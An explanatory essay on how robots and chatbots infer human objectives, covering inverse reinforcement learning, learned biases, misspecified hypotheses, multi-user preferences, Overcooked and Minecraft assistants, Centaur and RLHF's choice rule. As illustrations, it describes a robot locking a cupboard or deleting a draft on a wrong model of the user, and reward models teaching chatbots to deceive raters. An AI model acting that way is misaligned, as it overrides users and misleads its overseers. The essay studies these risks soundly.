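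A theory of how people think might still reveal something that a list of their choices can't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice at the last bet of a poker game. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his manner that he has the better hand. These opposite objectives lead to the same action through different steps of reasoning. A researcher who could inspect those steps might be able to tell which objective she had, but only if they knew what each step represented. Nothing in a brain is labelled "chance of winning", as a variable in a computer program might be.

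No real robot will have π either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that even complete records of an AI agent's behaviour in one setting are not always enough to determine what it would do in another.

A wrong normative assumption can also lead a robot to take decisions away from the user. The more of her behaviour the robot attributes to error, the better deciding for her will score by its own estimate of her objective. For example, if the robot treats her eating cake as certainly a mistake, locking the cupboard would score well by that estimate.

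### Where the judgement could come from

People often call each other irrational, and they often agree about who is. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the theorem applies to people too, so those who agree must already share normative assumptions, which a robot might use. They assert this agreement without measuring it, and their own examples show where it fails. In a 1984 study, Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices in a well-known puzzle about gambles were rational. The participants disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Presumably most people would agree that nobody burns a dinner on purpose, but they might well disagree about the cake.

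Stuart Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) describes two possibilities for how many human judgements a robot would need. In the optimistic one, programmers label a few examples of biases and preferences, and the robot can then make sense of psychology papers, novels and everything else people have written about what they want. In the pessimistic one, the categories are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong argues that the effect of irrelevant numbers on prices is formally very close to a taste, and has little in common with other biases such as hindsight. Reading more would not solve the problem. When the dieter says "I shouldn't have eaten that", she may be reporting a goal or just making a customary remark. To tell which, the robot would already need the understanding it was supposed to get from her words.

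In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. The dieter eats the cake, but might object if a robot offered to bring her cake every day. Where action and approval differ, a bias may be distorting one of them. The comparison shows a robot where to look for bias, but someone still has to decide that the dieter's approval is a better guide than her actions.

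Resource rationality, which treats apparent mistakes as a good use of limited time and attention, is also a normative assumption, and it needn't single out one objective. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) presents a method that models people as rationing their attention, and it produces a set of rewards and attention costs that fit the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann consider explaining biases as behaviour that was optimal for our ancestors, but they object that this would equate people's goals with surviving and reproducing, when people plainly want other things too.

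### Learning the bias along with the objective

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, investigated how little a robot needs to assume about human biases. Assuming the wrong bias can lead a robot to do harm. In their example, a student expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A robot that attributes this to impatience might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete her draft so that she can do it again.

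The researchers assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also had to assume either that her objective was known in some tasks or that she was close to rational. The robot's planner was a neural network that took a map and a set of rewards and produced behaviour. The researchers could hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until it behaved like the person, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

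They simulated twelve people. One was rational, two had hyperbolic discounting (one naive, one sophisticated), one was short-sighted, and two were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six were the same six with Boltzmann noise added. They moved through random 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties, and the robot observed their behaviour in 8,000 mazes. When it was given the objectives for 7,000 of these, it learned the planner from them and inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. When it was given no objectives, its network first learned to imitate a simulated rational agent, then learned the biases and the rewards together.

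The table shows how much reward the robot earned by planning for the objective it had inferred, as a share of the maximum.

| What the robot assumed or learned | Rational person | Same person with Boltzmann noise | Average of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rational | 87.3% | 8.5% | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 73.9% | 90.7% | 79.7% |
| Learned the bias, some objectives known | 86.9% | 91.4% | 89.5% |
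| Learned the bias from a rational start | 88.5% | 91.3% | 86.4% |
| Learned the bias without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Assumed near-rational, exact calculation | 98.1% | 8.7% | 71.9% |

On average, learning the bias worked better than assuming there was none. But the network only approximates planning, which made the results considerably worse. The last row replaces the network with an exact calculation that ignores bias. This calculation did better than both learning methods for all six people without noise, five of whom were biased, but it failed badly for some of the noisy ones. Shah and colleagues concluded that designers need something between a fixed bias and a fully learned one, at least until networks get better at planning.

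The fifth row illustrates the theorem. Without the rational start, the robot predicted behaviour better than any other version did. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the rational person's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent with the rational start. Yet the rewards it inferred were almost useless. The robot with the rational start had the same network and data and made worse predictions, but it was far more useful because its designers had built in the assumption that people roughly get what they want.

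### Nobody can look up the right answer

Shah and colleagues could check their robot's answers only because they had chosen the simulated people's rewards, which was one of their reasons for using simulation. Researchers who work with real people usually avoid the problem of unknown rewards by assigning objectives. Participants in the coloured-tile experiment knew which tiles would lose them points. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that they know what their participants' input was about because "we tell users what to optimize for".

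An experiment of this kind tests whether a robot can infer the instruction a volunteer was given. This is a reasonable test when the task is to keep a cup away from a laptop, since someone following that instruction probably moves much like someone who cares about the laptop. It is a poor test for the dieter, because a volunteer paid to act like one doesn't have a dieter's half-meant resolution. She also has wishes of her own, and if she takes a shortcut because she wants to go home, the researchers will mistake it for an error.

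The most promising of Shah's methods has the same difficulty, because it needs tasks for which the robot is already given the person's objective. In a real kitchen, someone has to provide those objectives by judging what the person wanted.

Researchers can also ask a real user what she wants, watch for regret, or check whether she still uses the robot a month later. Her responses are more behaviour to interpret, but each kind of evidence can mislead in a different way, so agreement among them is stronger evidence than any one alone. If the dieter asks the robot to hide the cake, thanks it that evening and thanks it again a month later, the lapse reading looks very plausible. The greedy reading still fits, because she may have thanked the robot for reasons other than approving of what it did. A designer who dismisses that reading assumes that people are usually sincere and usually know what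 they want, which seems a modest assumption.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest looking for rewards that would still lead to the desired behaviour in a different environment, a less ambitious target than a person's true rewards. Somebody would have to say which behaviour is desired in that environment.

### Wishes that aren't on the robot's list

Even with a sound normative assumption, a robot can infer only the objectives it has considered. In Bobu and colleagues' study, twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered three objectives they might have: moving smoothly and efficiently, keeping the cup near the table, and keeping it away from the laptop. When participants had to protect the laptop, the robot correctly inferred that objective with high confidence from ten of the twelve demonstrations.

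The researchers then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, an objective that wasn't on the robot's list. The robot treated β as a measure of how well it could explain each demonstration, like the robot that kept clear of pedestrians whose movements it couldn't explain. Its confidence in every objective on the list dropped, as it should have. But when participants started from a different position, some routes that avoided their bodies also avoided the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop.

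Bobu and colleagues use the same idea when someone pushes the arm to correct it. The robot updates the weight it puts on each item on its list:

new weight = old weight − α × P(the push concerns something on the list) × (change in that item caused by the push)

Here α sets the size of each step. An ordinary learner assumes the probability is 1. If someone twists the arm to keep the cup upright and accidentally lowers it, that learner infers that she wants the cup near the table, and the arm starts to wobble as corrections accumulate. With a probability of 0.1, the same push has a tenth of the effect. The robot still doesn't learn that she wants the cup upright, but it draws fewer false conclusions.

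A longer list of things people might care about helps only up to a point, because it also gives the robot more wrong objectives that could explain what it sees. Demonstrations from more varied situations would help, since a wrong objective is unlikely to fit them all. Someone had to think of putting spilled coffee on the list, and a better theory of how people choose would not have removed that need.

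### Options the user never had

A robot also has to know what a person could have done instead. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging. A plain packet on the same shelf is cheaper and holds more, but she doesn't notice it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

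They simulated the problem with routes across four grids containing patches of lava. Reaching the goal was worth 2 points. The robot's list of possible routes differed from the person's real options in five ways, and they tested 24 random cases of each. The last column compares this robot with one that had the right list.

| Error in the robot's list | Was the best route really open to the person? | Average loss in points |
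|---|---|---|
| Leaves out routes she had | Yes | 0.04 |
| Includes routes she didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Both | Yes | 0.00 |
| Includes routes she didn't have | No | 0.23 |
| Both | No | 2.06 |

Most errors did no harm, and a few helped. The average in the bottom row is high because of some extreme cases, the worst of which lost 24.7 points. In one such case, the person had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and took the slightly better one. The robot's list of her options omitted the other route and included several shorter, safer ones that she didn't have. Her choice was the worst on that list, so the robot inferred that she liked lava and long routes.

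Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of a long list. The table supports this when the best option was available, but the peanut example shows the risk, since the list there was already too long. A psychological model of attention might help by predicting that the shopper would overlook the plain packet, but the robot could not learn from it that the shop had sold out of that packet that morning, or that she had only enough cash for one small bag.

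### When users disagree

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes one user with one θ, but a kitchen robot will usually serve several people. Suppose a cook picks salad over soup 88 per cent of the time, and her flatmate picks soup over salad 73 per cent of the time. The formula for Boltzmann-rational choice implies that β times the difference in value is about 2 for the cook and 1 for the flatmate. If both have the same β, a robot that maximizes their total value should make salad. But if the cook's β is 2 and the flatmate's is 0.5, the differences in value are 1 and 2, and the robot should make soup.

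The users' behaviour reveals only the product of β, which measures how consistently a person chooses what they value more, and the difference in value between the options. It therefore can't show whether a user has stronger preferences or just chooses more consistently. The robot could choose a dish for one user without knowing β, but with two users it has to decide how much one person's satisfaction counts against the other's, and no experiment on either of them will reveal that.

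The robot could avoid the comparison by taking a vote, but then someone has to choose the voting rule and decide whether guests and children can vote and whether three mild preferences for peanut sauce can outweigh one allergy. In his comment on Armstrong's essay, Martin says combining people's preferences inevitably seems to need strong normative assumptions. He hopes a more sophisticated voting system could need fewer of them, but doesn't expect it to eliminate them.

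Disagreement also weakens the case for a pragmatic robot. A single user who shares the robot's reward benefits from making her wishes clear. But if two people want different amounts of chilli and know that the robot will split the difference, each has a reason to exaggerate, and a robot that expects honest teaching would believe them both.

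## Whether learning from data can replace a theory of cognition

Someone has to judge which parts of a user's behaviour express her values, but the rest of a human model may not need a psychological theory. A network trained on recordings of cooks could learn how often a cook waits when she wants salad, without assuming anything about why. Since 2019, researchers have tested this idea in simulated driving, cooking and building.

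### Merging in front of another driver

Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, gave three kinds of robot the same driving task. The robot's car is in the middle of three lanes, and two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. A person drives behind the robot's car, in the left or middle lane. The robot can let her pass and lose time, or move into the left lane ahead of her and rely on her to make room.

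One robot used a theory of mind. It assumed that the driver cares about five things: keeping clear of other cars, staying in the middle of her lane, making progress, avoiding sharp manoeuvres and staying on the road. It learned the weights θ on these by inverse reinforcement learning, then predicted her driving by working out her best response to its own plan:

predicted driving = the driving that maximises her reward, given the robot's plan and θ

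A "black-box" robot used a neural network trained to predict the human driver's actions from both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan. A "model-free" robot learned to drive by trial and error, without making any predictions.

The theory-based and black-box robots both started with recordings of the person driving alone. These were enough for the theory-based robot to merge in front of her. It had learned that she keeps clear of obstacles, so it predicted that she would slow down for a car moving into her lane, although the recordings never showed her doing so. The black-box network had no examples of her reacting to another car. It predicted that she would drive the same way whatever the robot did, so the robot let her pass.

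More recordings of her driving near a car that kept a constant speed didn't solve this problem, because they showed only mild reactions. Letting the black-box robot collect its own data didn't help either, because it never tried to merge, so its data contained no examples of anyone making room. It improved only when the researchers supplied recordings of the best possible merge, and even then it needed about ten times as much data as the theory-based robot. The model-free robot needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did much worse.

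The simulated driver behaved exactly as the theory assumed, which gave the theory-based robot an unfair advantage. Swamy and colleagues therefore created eight drivers who broke the theory's assumptions. One had blind spots, one planned a single step ahead, one stopped in panic when a car came close behind her, and one tried to stay in front of robot cars. The theory-based robot generally did better at first. With enough data, the black-box robot performed as well in most cases, but never better.

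Part of this robustness was luck. The robot's planner looked only a few steps ahead. Accurately predicting that the aggressive driver would not give way made hanging back look best over those few steps. The theory wrongly predicted that she would slow down, so the robot forced its way in and earned more reward over the whole drive. The wrong prediction made up for the short-sighted planner, much as a wrong human model made up for wrong starting beliefs in Milli and Dragan's example. In another task the two faults could make each other worse. Swamy and colleagues expect a black-box model to perform better in general if it has enough data of the right kind.

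The researchers also trained both models on the original driver and tested them on the eight altered drivers without further training. The theory-based robot did better with five of them. Three of those five drove slowly, which made merging easy, but the black-box network predicted them badly because their driving was unlike anything in its data.

The drivers were all simulated, with only the quirks the researchers had thought of, but the experiment still shows what a theory can add. Recordings of people cooking alone, for example, don't show what a cook does when a robot reaches for the knife she wants. A theory that cooks avoid collisions gives the robot a reasonable first guess.

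### Overcooked, with and without human data

A robot needs to anticipate people's mistakes more when it works with them than when it competes with them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the robot plans for its opponent's best move and expects 3 points, but it gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the robot expects its partner to choose well and earn them both 8 points, but they get 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

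The researchers then built a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and used behaviour cloning to train an artificial partner on half of the recordings. One robot trained with this partner, while others trained only with artificial agents like themselves.

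The robots trained without human data did very well with each other but badly with people. In one kitchen, such a robot used only the top pot and waited for soup from that pot while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a study with 60 people, the robot trained with the clone scored significantly higher overall. It was ahead in three of the five kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two.

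The clone contained no theory of how people think, so this result supports using human data but is little evidence for or against cognitive models. The way a robot uses the data also matters. In simulation, a robot that planned each move in detail did well with an exact model of its partner, but got stuck in loops when it used the clone and its partner differed slightly from it.

Another explanation, which Carroll and colleagues considered unlikely, was that training with an erratic partner might simply expose a robot to more situations. Two years later, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) showed how much a robot can learn from varied partners alone. They trained 32 agents separately, without human data, so that each developed its own habits, and saved a copy of each at the start, middle and end of training. The robot then learned to work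 with all 96 copies, which ranged from beginners to experts.

In games with 114 people, this robot delivered more soups than any of its rivals, including one trained with a clone, and people preferred it. Without the beginners, the copies from earlier in training, its deliveries fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game with a simulated human and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner who moved at random. Real players spent much of the time standing still, which a robot trained only with experts would seldom have seen. However, the clone in this comparison was trained on very little data, half of the recordings from five games per kitchen.

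In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) later found that most failures with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked happen because the robot encounters situations that were absent from its training. Adding such situations to the training largely removed the problem. They concluded that the game is a poor test of coordination, which makes both earlier studies weak evidence about whether robots need to understand people. A study with 40 people, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), also succeeded in the original game by training robots with varied, imperfect artificial partners.

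The original game also leaves out the main problem of value alignment, because the robot knows from the start what earns points. Strouse and colleagues say that their method needs a known, fixed reward and isn't designed to infer preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which a player who dislikes onions fetches only tomatoes, but a robot trained by Strouse's method adds onions anyway and makes the soup worthless. The paper proposes training the robot with partners who have a range of preferences, including some that earn fewer points. A designer who does this no longer needs a theory of how people choose, but she still has to think of what they might want.

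### Programs written by language models

Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens in which the players have to settle on a convention, so seeing every situation is not enough. Until recently, methods that did well with a familiar partner failed in these kitchens with a stranger. In late 2026, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues got much better results by asking language models to write the robot's policy as a computer program (*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*). The model had up to two hours to write a program for each player, watch the programs play together, and revise them. The finished programs ran without the model.

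The scores in the table are averages over six kitchens. An unfamiliar partner here is one produced by a separate run of the same method. Scores can be negative because mistakes lose points.

| Method | With the partner it trained with | With an unfamiliar partner |
|---|---|---|
| Training with copies of itself | 171 | −17 |
| The same, with extra situations added | 164 | 12 |
| Strouse's method | 58 | 16 |
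| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Nobody gave the language models a theory of cognition or recordings of people playing. But they had learned from a great deal of human writing, and Chirra and colleagues accept that this shared background may have helped separate runs develop compatible habits. Memorised solutions are a less likely explanation, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens and the programs worked well in two new ones.

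The programs contain models of a partner. Some predict how the partner will respond, signal which convention they will follow, and switch if the partner departs from it. So the robot still has an explicit theory of its partner, written by a language model. Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*, found signs of partner modelling in language models that control game characters directly.

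Designers can also give a robot knowledge about people in plain English. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Regular players often agree beforehand on what certain hints mean. Chirra and colleagues gave the language models a written guide to one such set of conventions. When paired with a bot that follows those conventions, the resulting programs scored between 18 and 20 out of 25, while earlier methods, which had no guide, scored between 4 and 6.

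Combining the programs with ordinary training worked better still. The researchers trained a network by letting it play with copies of itself, and added a penalty for departing from the program's moves:

training loss = loss from self-play + 0.2 × loss from disagreeing with the program

The best of these networks scored 21.8 when playing with bots trained on more than 147,000 games between people. The best earlier method scored 19.7, and the best program on its own scored 19.3. No live person took part in these tests, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people.

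### Eight models of a Minecraft player

The assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues built for Minecraft has to infer its user's objective, because only the user can see a plan of the house. Its neural network makes four estimates: which action to take, how much reward to expect from here on, which block belongs at each position in the finished house, and what the user will do next. Before acting, the assistant tries out sequences of moves in its head, using its prediction of the user's replies. It scores each step by averaging over the houses she might want:

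expected reward = sum over θ of P(θ | everything seen so far) × R(state, user's action, assistant's action; θ)

A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. If a block has probability p of being right, placing it changes the score by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so leaving aside later effects, the assistant should place it when p is above one half. A standard reinforcement learning method that had to learn prediction and action together built almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. With the same simulated user, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house and cut the user's work from 200 actions to 158.

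To train such an assistant, the designer needs a simulated user. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight:

| Human model | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational, from reinforcement learning | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Near-optimal planner | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone of people building alone | 2.11 | 30% | 58% |
| Clone of people with a helper | 2.13 | 40% | 71% |
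| Clone of both | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| First clone plus planning | 2.18 | 66% | 82% |
| Second clone plus planning | 2.25 | 74% | 92% |
| Third clone plus planning | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The prediction error is the cross-entropy for people building alone, which is the average of −ln(probability the model assigned to the person's actual move). An error of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of 15 per cent, which is good when there are more than 20,000 possible actions. The noisily rational model's error of 12.23 corresponds to about 1 in 200,000, which is worse than chance, since picking actions at random would score about 10.

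This result doesn't refute every Boltzmann model, since one with β = 0 chooses at random and would have scored better. It does show that the tested model's noise level was badly wrong. The model described a fast, nearly perfect builder, but real people kept doing things that such a builder almost never does.

The clones, by contrast, predicted single moves well but built far too slowly. After a clone misplaces a block, it is in a situation that no person in its data was in, so its next move is more likely to be wrong too. In the worst case, the accumulated error grows with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the error.

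Adding planning largely fixed this. The combined model starts from the moves to which the clone assigns high probability and favours those that bring the house closer to completion. This adds a small amount of theory, namely that people look ahead and want to finish. Laidlaw and colleagues balanced imitation and planning so that the model built at about the same speed as people, which made its predictions slightly worse.

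They then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight simulated users. The clones with planning produced the best assistants, and the two models without human data produced the worst. The most accurate predictor didn't produce the best assistant, which fits the earlier finding that predictive accuracy doesn't guarantee good inference.

The human data consisted of only 18 building sessions by five people. But Laidlaw and colleagues had assigned the houses, so they knew the objective behind every recorded move. With that information, a clone can learn P(a | s, θ) without any psychology. Data replaced most of the theory here, but recordings of cooks whose wishes nobody knows would not be enough.

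Finally, 16 new participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert, in varying order. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also had to place or break significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Its response to corrections impressed them. If they broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the others.

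A partly learned human model has therefore helped to produce an assistant that real people found useful. But the imitator was a weak baseline, because it had only nine sessions of expert help to copy. The study also didn't have people use an assistant trained with the noisily rational model, so the evidence that a better human model makes a better assistant comes from simulated users.

### A language model trained on psychology experiments

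A model trained to imitate five Minecraft players is no use in a kitchen. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to build a single model, Centaur, of human behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words. They described 160 psychology experiments in plain English, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained the language model Llama 3.1 to predict each choice.

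The table shows prediction errors, measured as before. The cognitive models are ones that psychologists developed for each kind of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without this training | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
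| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

An error of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a person's choice a probability of 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the cognitive models. It outperformed them in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. Centaur could also predict behaviour in tasks it had not seen, since its training data included no logical reasoning and no gambling task with exactly three options. In one of these tests, the cognitive model did much worse than Llama, which had no special training. A theory therefore does not always have the advantage in new situations that was so clear in the driving study. When trained without the recordings of ideal merges, Swamy's black-box network had seen only mild reactions to another car and never a driver making room for one, whereas Centaur had seen millions of choices in psychology experiments,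 some closely related to the new tasks.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, deny that this makes Centaur a model of cognition. They argue that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms that rule out some behaviour. No serious theory, for example, is consistent with people remembering long lists better than short ones. Centaur's method could learn that pattern as easily as the real one if it were in the data, so they call Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition.

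Binz and colleagues have some evidence that Centaur's predictions are specific to people. In a study of economic games, it correctly predicted 64 per cent of human responses but only 35 per cent of an artificial agent's. This shows that Centaur has learned human patterns, but it doesn't fully answer Orr and colleagues' objection that the same method could have learned almost any other patterns.

In a later paper, *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), they also dispute that Centaur performs 160 different tasks. A person in a memory experiment remembers things and a person in a gambling experiment gambles, but in both cases Centaur reads the beginning of a story about someone in an experiment and predicts how it continues.

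Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tested whether Centaur's success is evidence of anything special about its inner workings. They used an experiment in which people make two choices in a row to reach a reward. Other language models were given a description of the task but no special training on people's choices in it. These models fit the choices almost as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that similar output is poor evidence of similar thinking, just as we learn little about how birds fly from an aeroplane's flight.

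These critics have a strong case about explanation, but a robot's designer may not need an explanation. Bayes' rule uses only the probability of each action under each objective, no matter how the robot estimates it. How a person's thinking produces her behaviour matters more when the same behaviour could serve opposite objectives, as with Alice's last poker bet, where even a robot that predicted her bets perfectly could not tell which objective she had.

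Centaur is also limited in practice because someone has to describe the situation in words, and a glance or a hesitation is hard to describe. The tests measured how well it predicts choices, not whether a robot could use it to infer what a person wants.

### The choice rule inside preference training

Data hasn't removed cognitive theory from ordinary chatbots either. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a network called a reward model learns to score answers from those comparisons, and the chatbot then learns to give answers with high scores. To get from comparisons to scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is

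P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r is the score. This is Luce's rule for two options, in the same Boltzmann form that robots use to interpret actions. There is no β because changing it would only rescale the scores. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. As with the cook's choices between salad and soup, an option chosen 88 per cent of the time gets a score 2 higher than the alternative, and one chosen 73 per cent of the time gets a score 1 higher. The network learns the scores from data, but the rule that links scores to choices is fixed before training. Direct preference optimisation is a popular method that uses no separate reward model, but its training rule comes from the same formula.

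The rule can cause the same errors in a reward model as in a robot. Suppose that raters lose concentration on one comparison in ten and pick at random. Even if answer A is harmless and answer B is disastrous, they will choose A only 95 per cent of the time, and the formula will put the difference in reward at 2.9. It therefore rates a disaster as only slightly worse than an answer that attentive raters would reject 88 per cent of the time.

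Pooling the answers of many raters causes another problem. A 73 per cent majority could mean that everyone slightly prefers A, or that 73 per cent of people strongly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B. The formula gives the same difference in both cases.

Systematic errors are more serious, because the formula does not account for them. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that people can be fooled into approving of unhelpful behaviour, which rewards a chatbot for deceiving them. If raters consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model will learn to score confidence highly, and more comparisons of the same kind will reinforce the error.

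A clone also uses exponentials to turn its network's output into probabilities, but it uses that output only to predict behaviour. Preference training uses the scores as a measure of what people value and optimises the chatbot for them, so the formula becomes a normative assumption as well as a psychological one.

### How Google DeepMind's robots get their objectives

Google DeepMind's robot models of July 2026 get their objectives mainly from what users tell them. The model card for *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a model that controls a robot's movements based on images and text, such as an instruction. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, users can give the larger system everyday commands and redirect it in ordinary language while it works.

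Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a reasoning model that can direct a separate model controlling a robot's movements. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* presents a benchmark that tests whether such a reasoning model enforces safety limits, recognises what is physically possible and asks people for clarification. The benchmark also tests whether it asks for human help when it is uncertain (Google DeepMind, 2026).

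A robot with a belief over objectives should ask when it is uncertain, if the answer is worth the interruption. But it can pass a test of whether it asks and still ask the wrong person or the wrong question. In Bila and colleagues' block-building study, two of the three language models asked often but didn't focus their questions on the unreliable speaker.

Google also reports that the model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it resume only when the area is clear. This rule protects people without predicting where they will walk or what they want. But it would also stop the robot from chopping vegetables next to a cook. To work beside her, the robot would need some model of what she is about to do.

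## Whether collaboration depends on inferring mental states

A robot chopping vegetables beside a cook has to anticipate her next move, but it may not have to infer what she is thinking. In *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026), Malte Jung argues that theory of mind is too narrow a foundation for robots that interact with people.

### A wave in a hallway

Someone walks towards you in a hallway, raises her hand and moves it from side to side. On the usual account, you recognise a wave, infer that she intends to greet you, and wave back. Jung finds three assumptions in this account.

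The assumption he calls "inside-out" is that meaning passes from hidden mental states to behaviour, so that someone's wish to greet you causes her to wave and you decode the wish from the wave. The "mentalizing" assumption is that you understand her by inference, as a detached observer could, rather than by interacting with her. The "sufficiency" assumption is that the wave and its surroundings contain everything needed to interpret it. In psychology's standard test of theory of mind, a child who takes no part in the scene watches one character put an object away and leave, then sees another character move it. The child has to say where the first character will look for it.

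Jung's alternative draws on conversation analysis, which studies how people organise talk turn by turn, and on the related theory of participatory sense-making. On this view, a raised hand is only a potential greeting, and the response makes it one. If a woman raises her hand, you wave back and she smiles, the two of you have greeted each other. If she looks past you at a friend, your wave fails as a greeting and you both adjust. Similarly, people say "thank you" because a favour makes it the expected next move, whatever they feel.

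He wants designers to build robots that predict plausible next actions instead of modelling inner states, and that learn how to start, sustain and repair an interaction. Such a robot would respond promptly, notice whether the person is reacting to it, and act when an expectation fails. It would treat each of its actions as a hypothesis about what is going on, then wait to see how the person responds.

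Jung credits theory of mind with major advances but predicts that robots built on it will plateau in the social situations they can handle. *Beyond Single Mindedness* (2023), by Dingemanse and colleagues from several disciplines, proposes a similar shift for cognitive science as a whole, with interaction at its centre.

In *Theory of Whose Mind?*, Elmadagli and Renoux (2026) urge social robotics to abandon the concept of theory of mind. They object that psychologists defined it largely by what autistic children supposedly lack, then treated that lack as evidence that theory of mind exists. They also cite findings that autistic people who improve on false-belief tests don't get better ratings for social adjustment from parents or teachers. These objections are a good reason not to design for one standard user. A robot that interprets a cook's averted gaze as a loss of interest will misread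 people who seldom make eye contact. But the criticism doesn't show that a robot can't infer what someone is cooking from an ingredient such as spinach. A robot could also learn each user's habits separately.

### How far the argument reaches

Jung's argument applies most strongly to robots that only observe. Plain inverse reinforcement learning makes all three assumptions he identifies, since it explains recorded behaviour by a hidden reward function and treats the robot as an outside observer.

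A CIRL robot works on the task with the user, and its moves change what she does next. The same user action can also mean different things in different tasks. For example, waiting signaled that the user wanted soup in ChefWorld but ruled soup out in the sandwich game. The robot can also act to learn about the user, because the value of a move in CIRL includes the value of what the robot will believe after she responds.

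Part of the criticism still applies. In CIRL, the objective exists before the first move and never changes, which is the inside-out assumption. The designer also solves the game beforehand to work out the conventions, whereas people settle theirs as they go. If a cook starts tapping the counter to mean "hurry up", a robot whose solution doesn't include that signal will ignore it.

How much the inside-out assumption matters depends on what the robot is meant to learn. Whether a raised hand was a greeting may be unsettled until someone responds, but a cook who has looked forward to soup all day wanted it before the robot moved. She and the robot could still coordinate smoothly on a salad she doesn't want, and training the robot only to sustain coordination would not penalize that outcome. Jung's argument is about social meaning, and it applies to objectives best when people form their preferences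 as they choose.

Jung's examples of machines that coordinate without inferring mental states support his argument less than they appear to. One is a planner for self-driving cars, published by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues in 2016, that accounts for how other drivers will react to the car. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) cites the same planner as an example of modelling a person's reward and choosing robot actions accordingly. A driver's reward function is a hidden state in Jung's sense, so the planner combines participation with inference.

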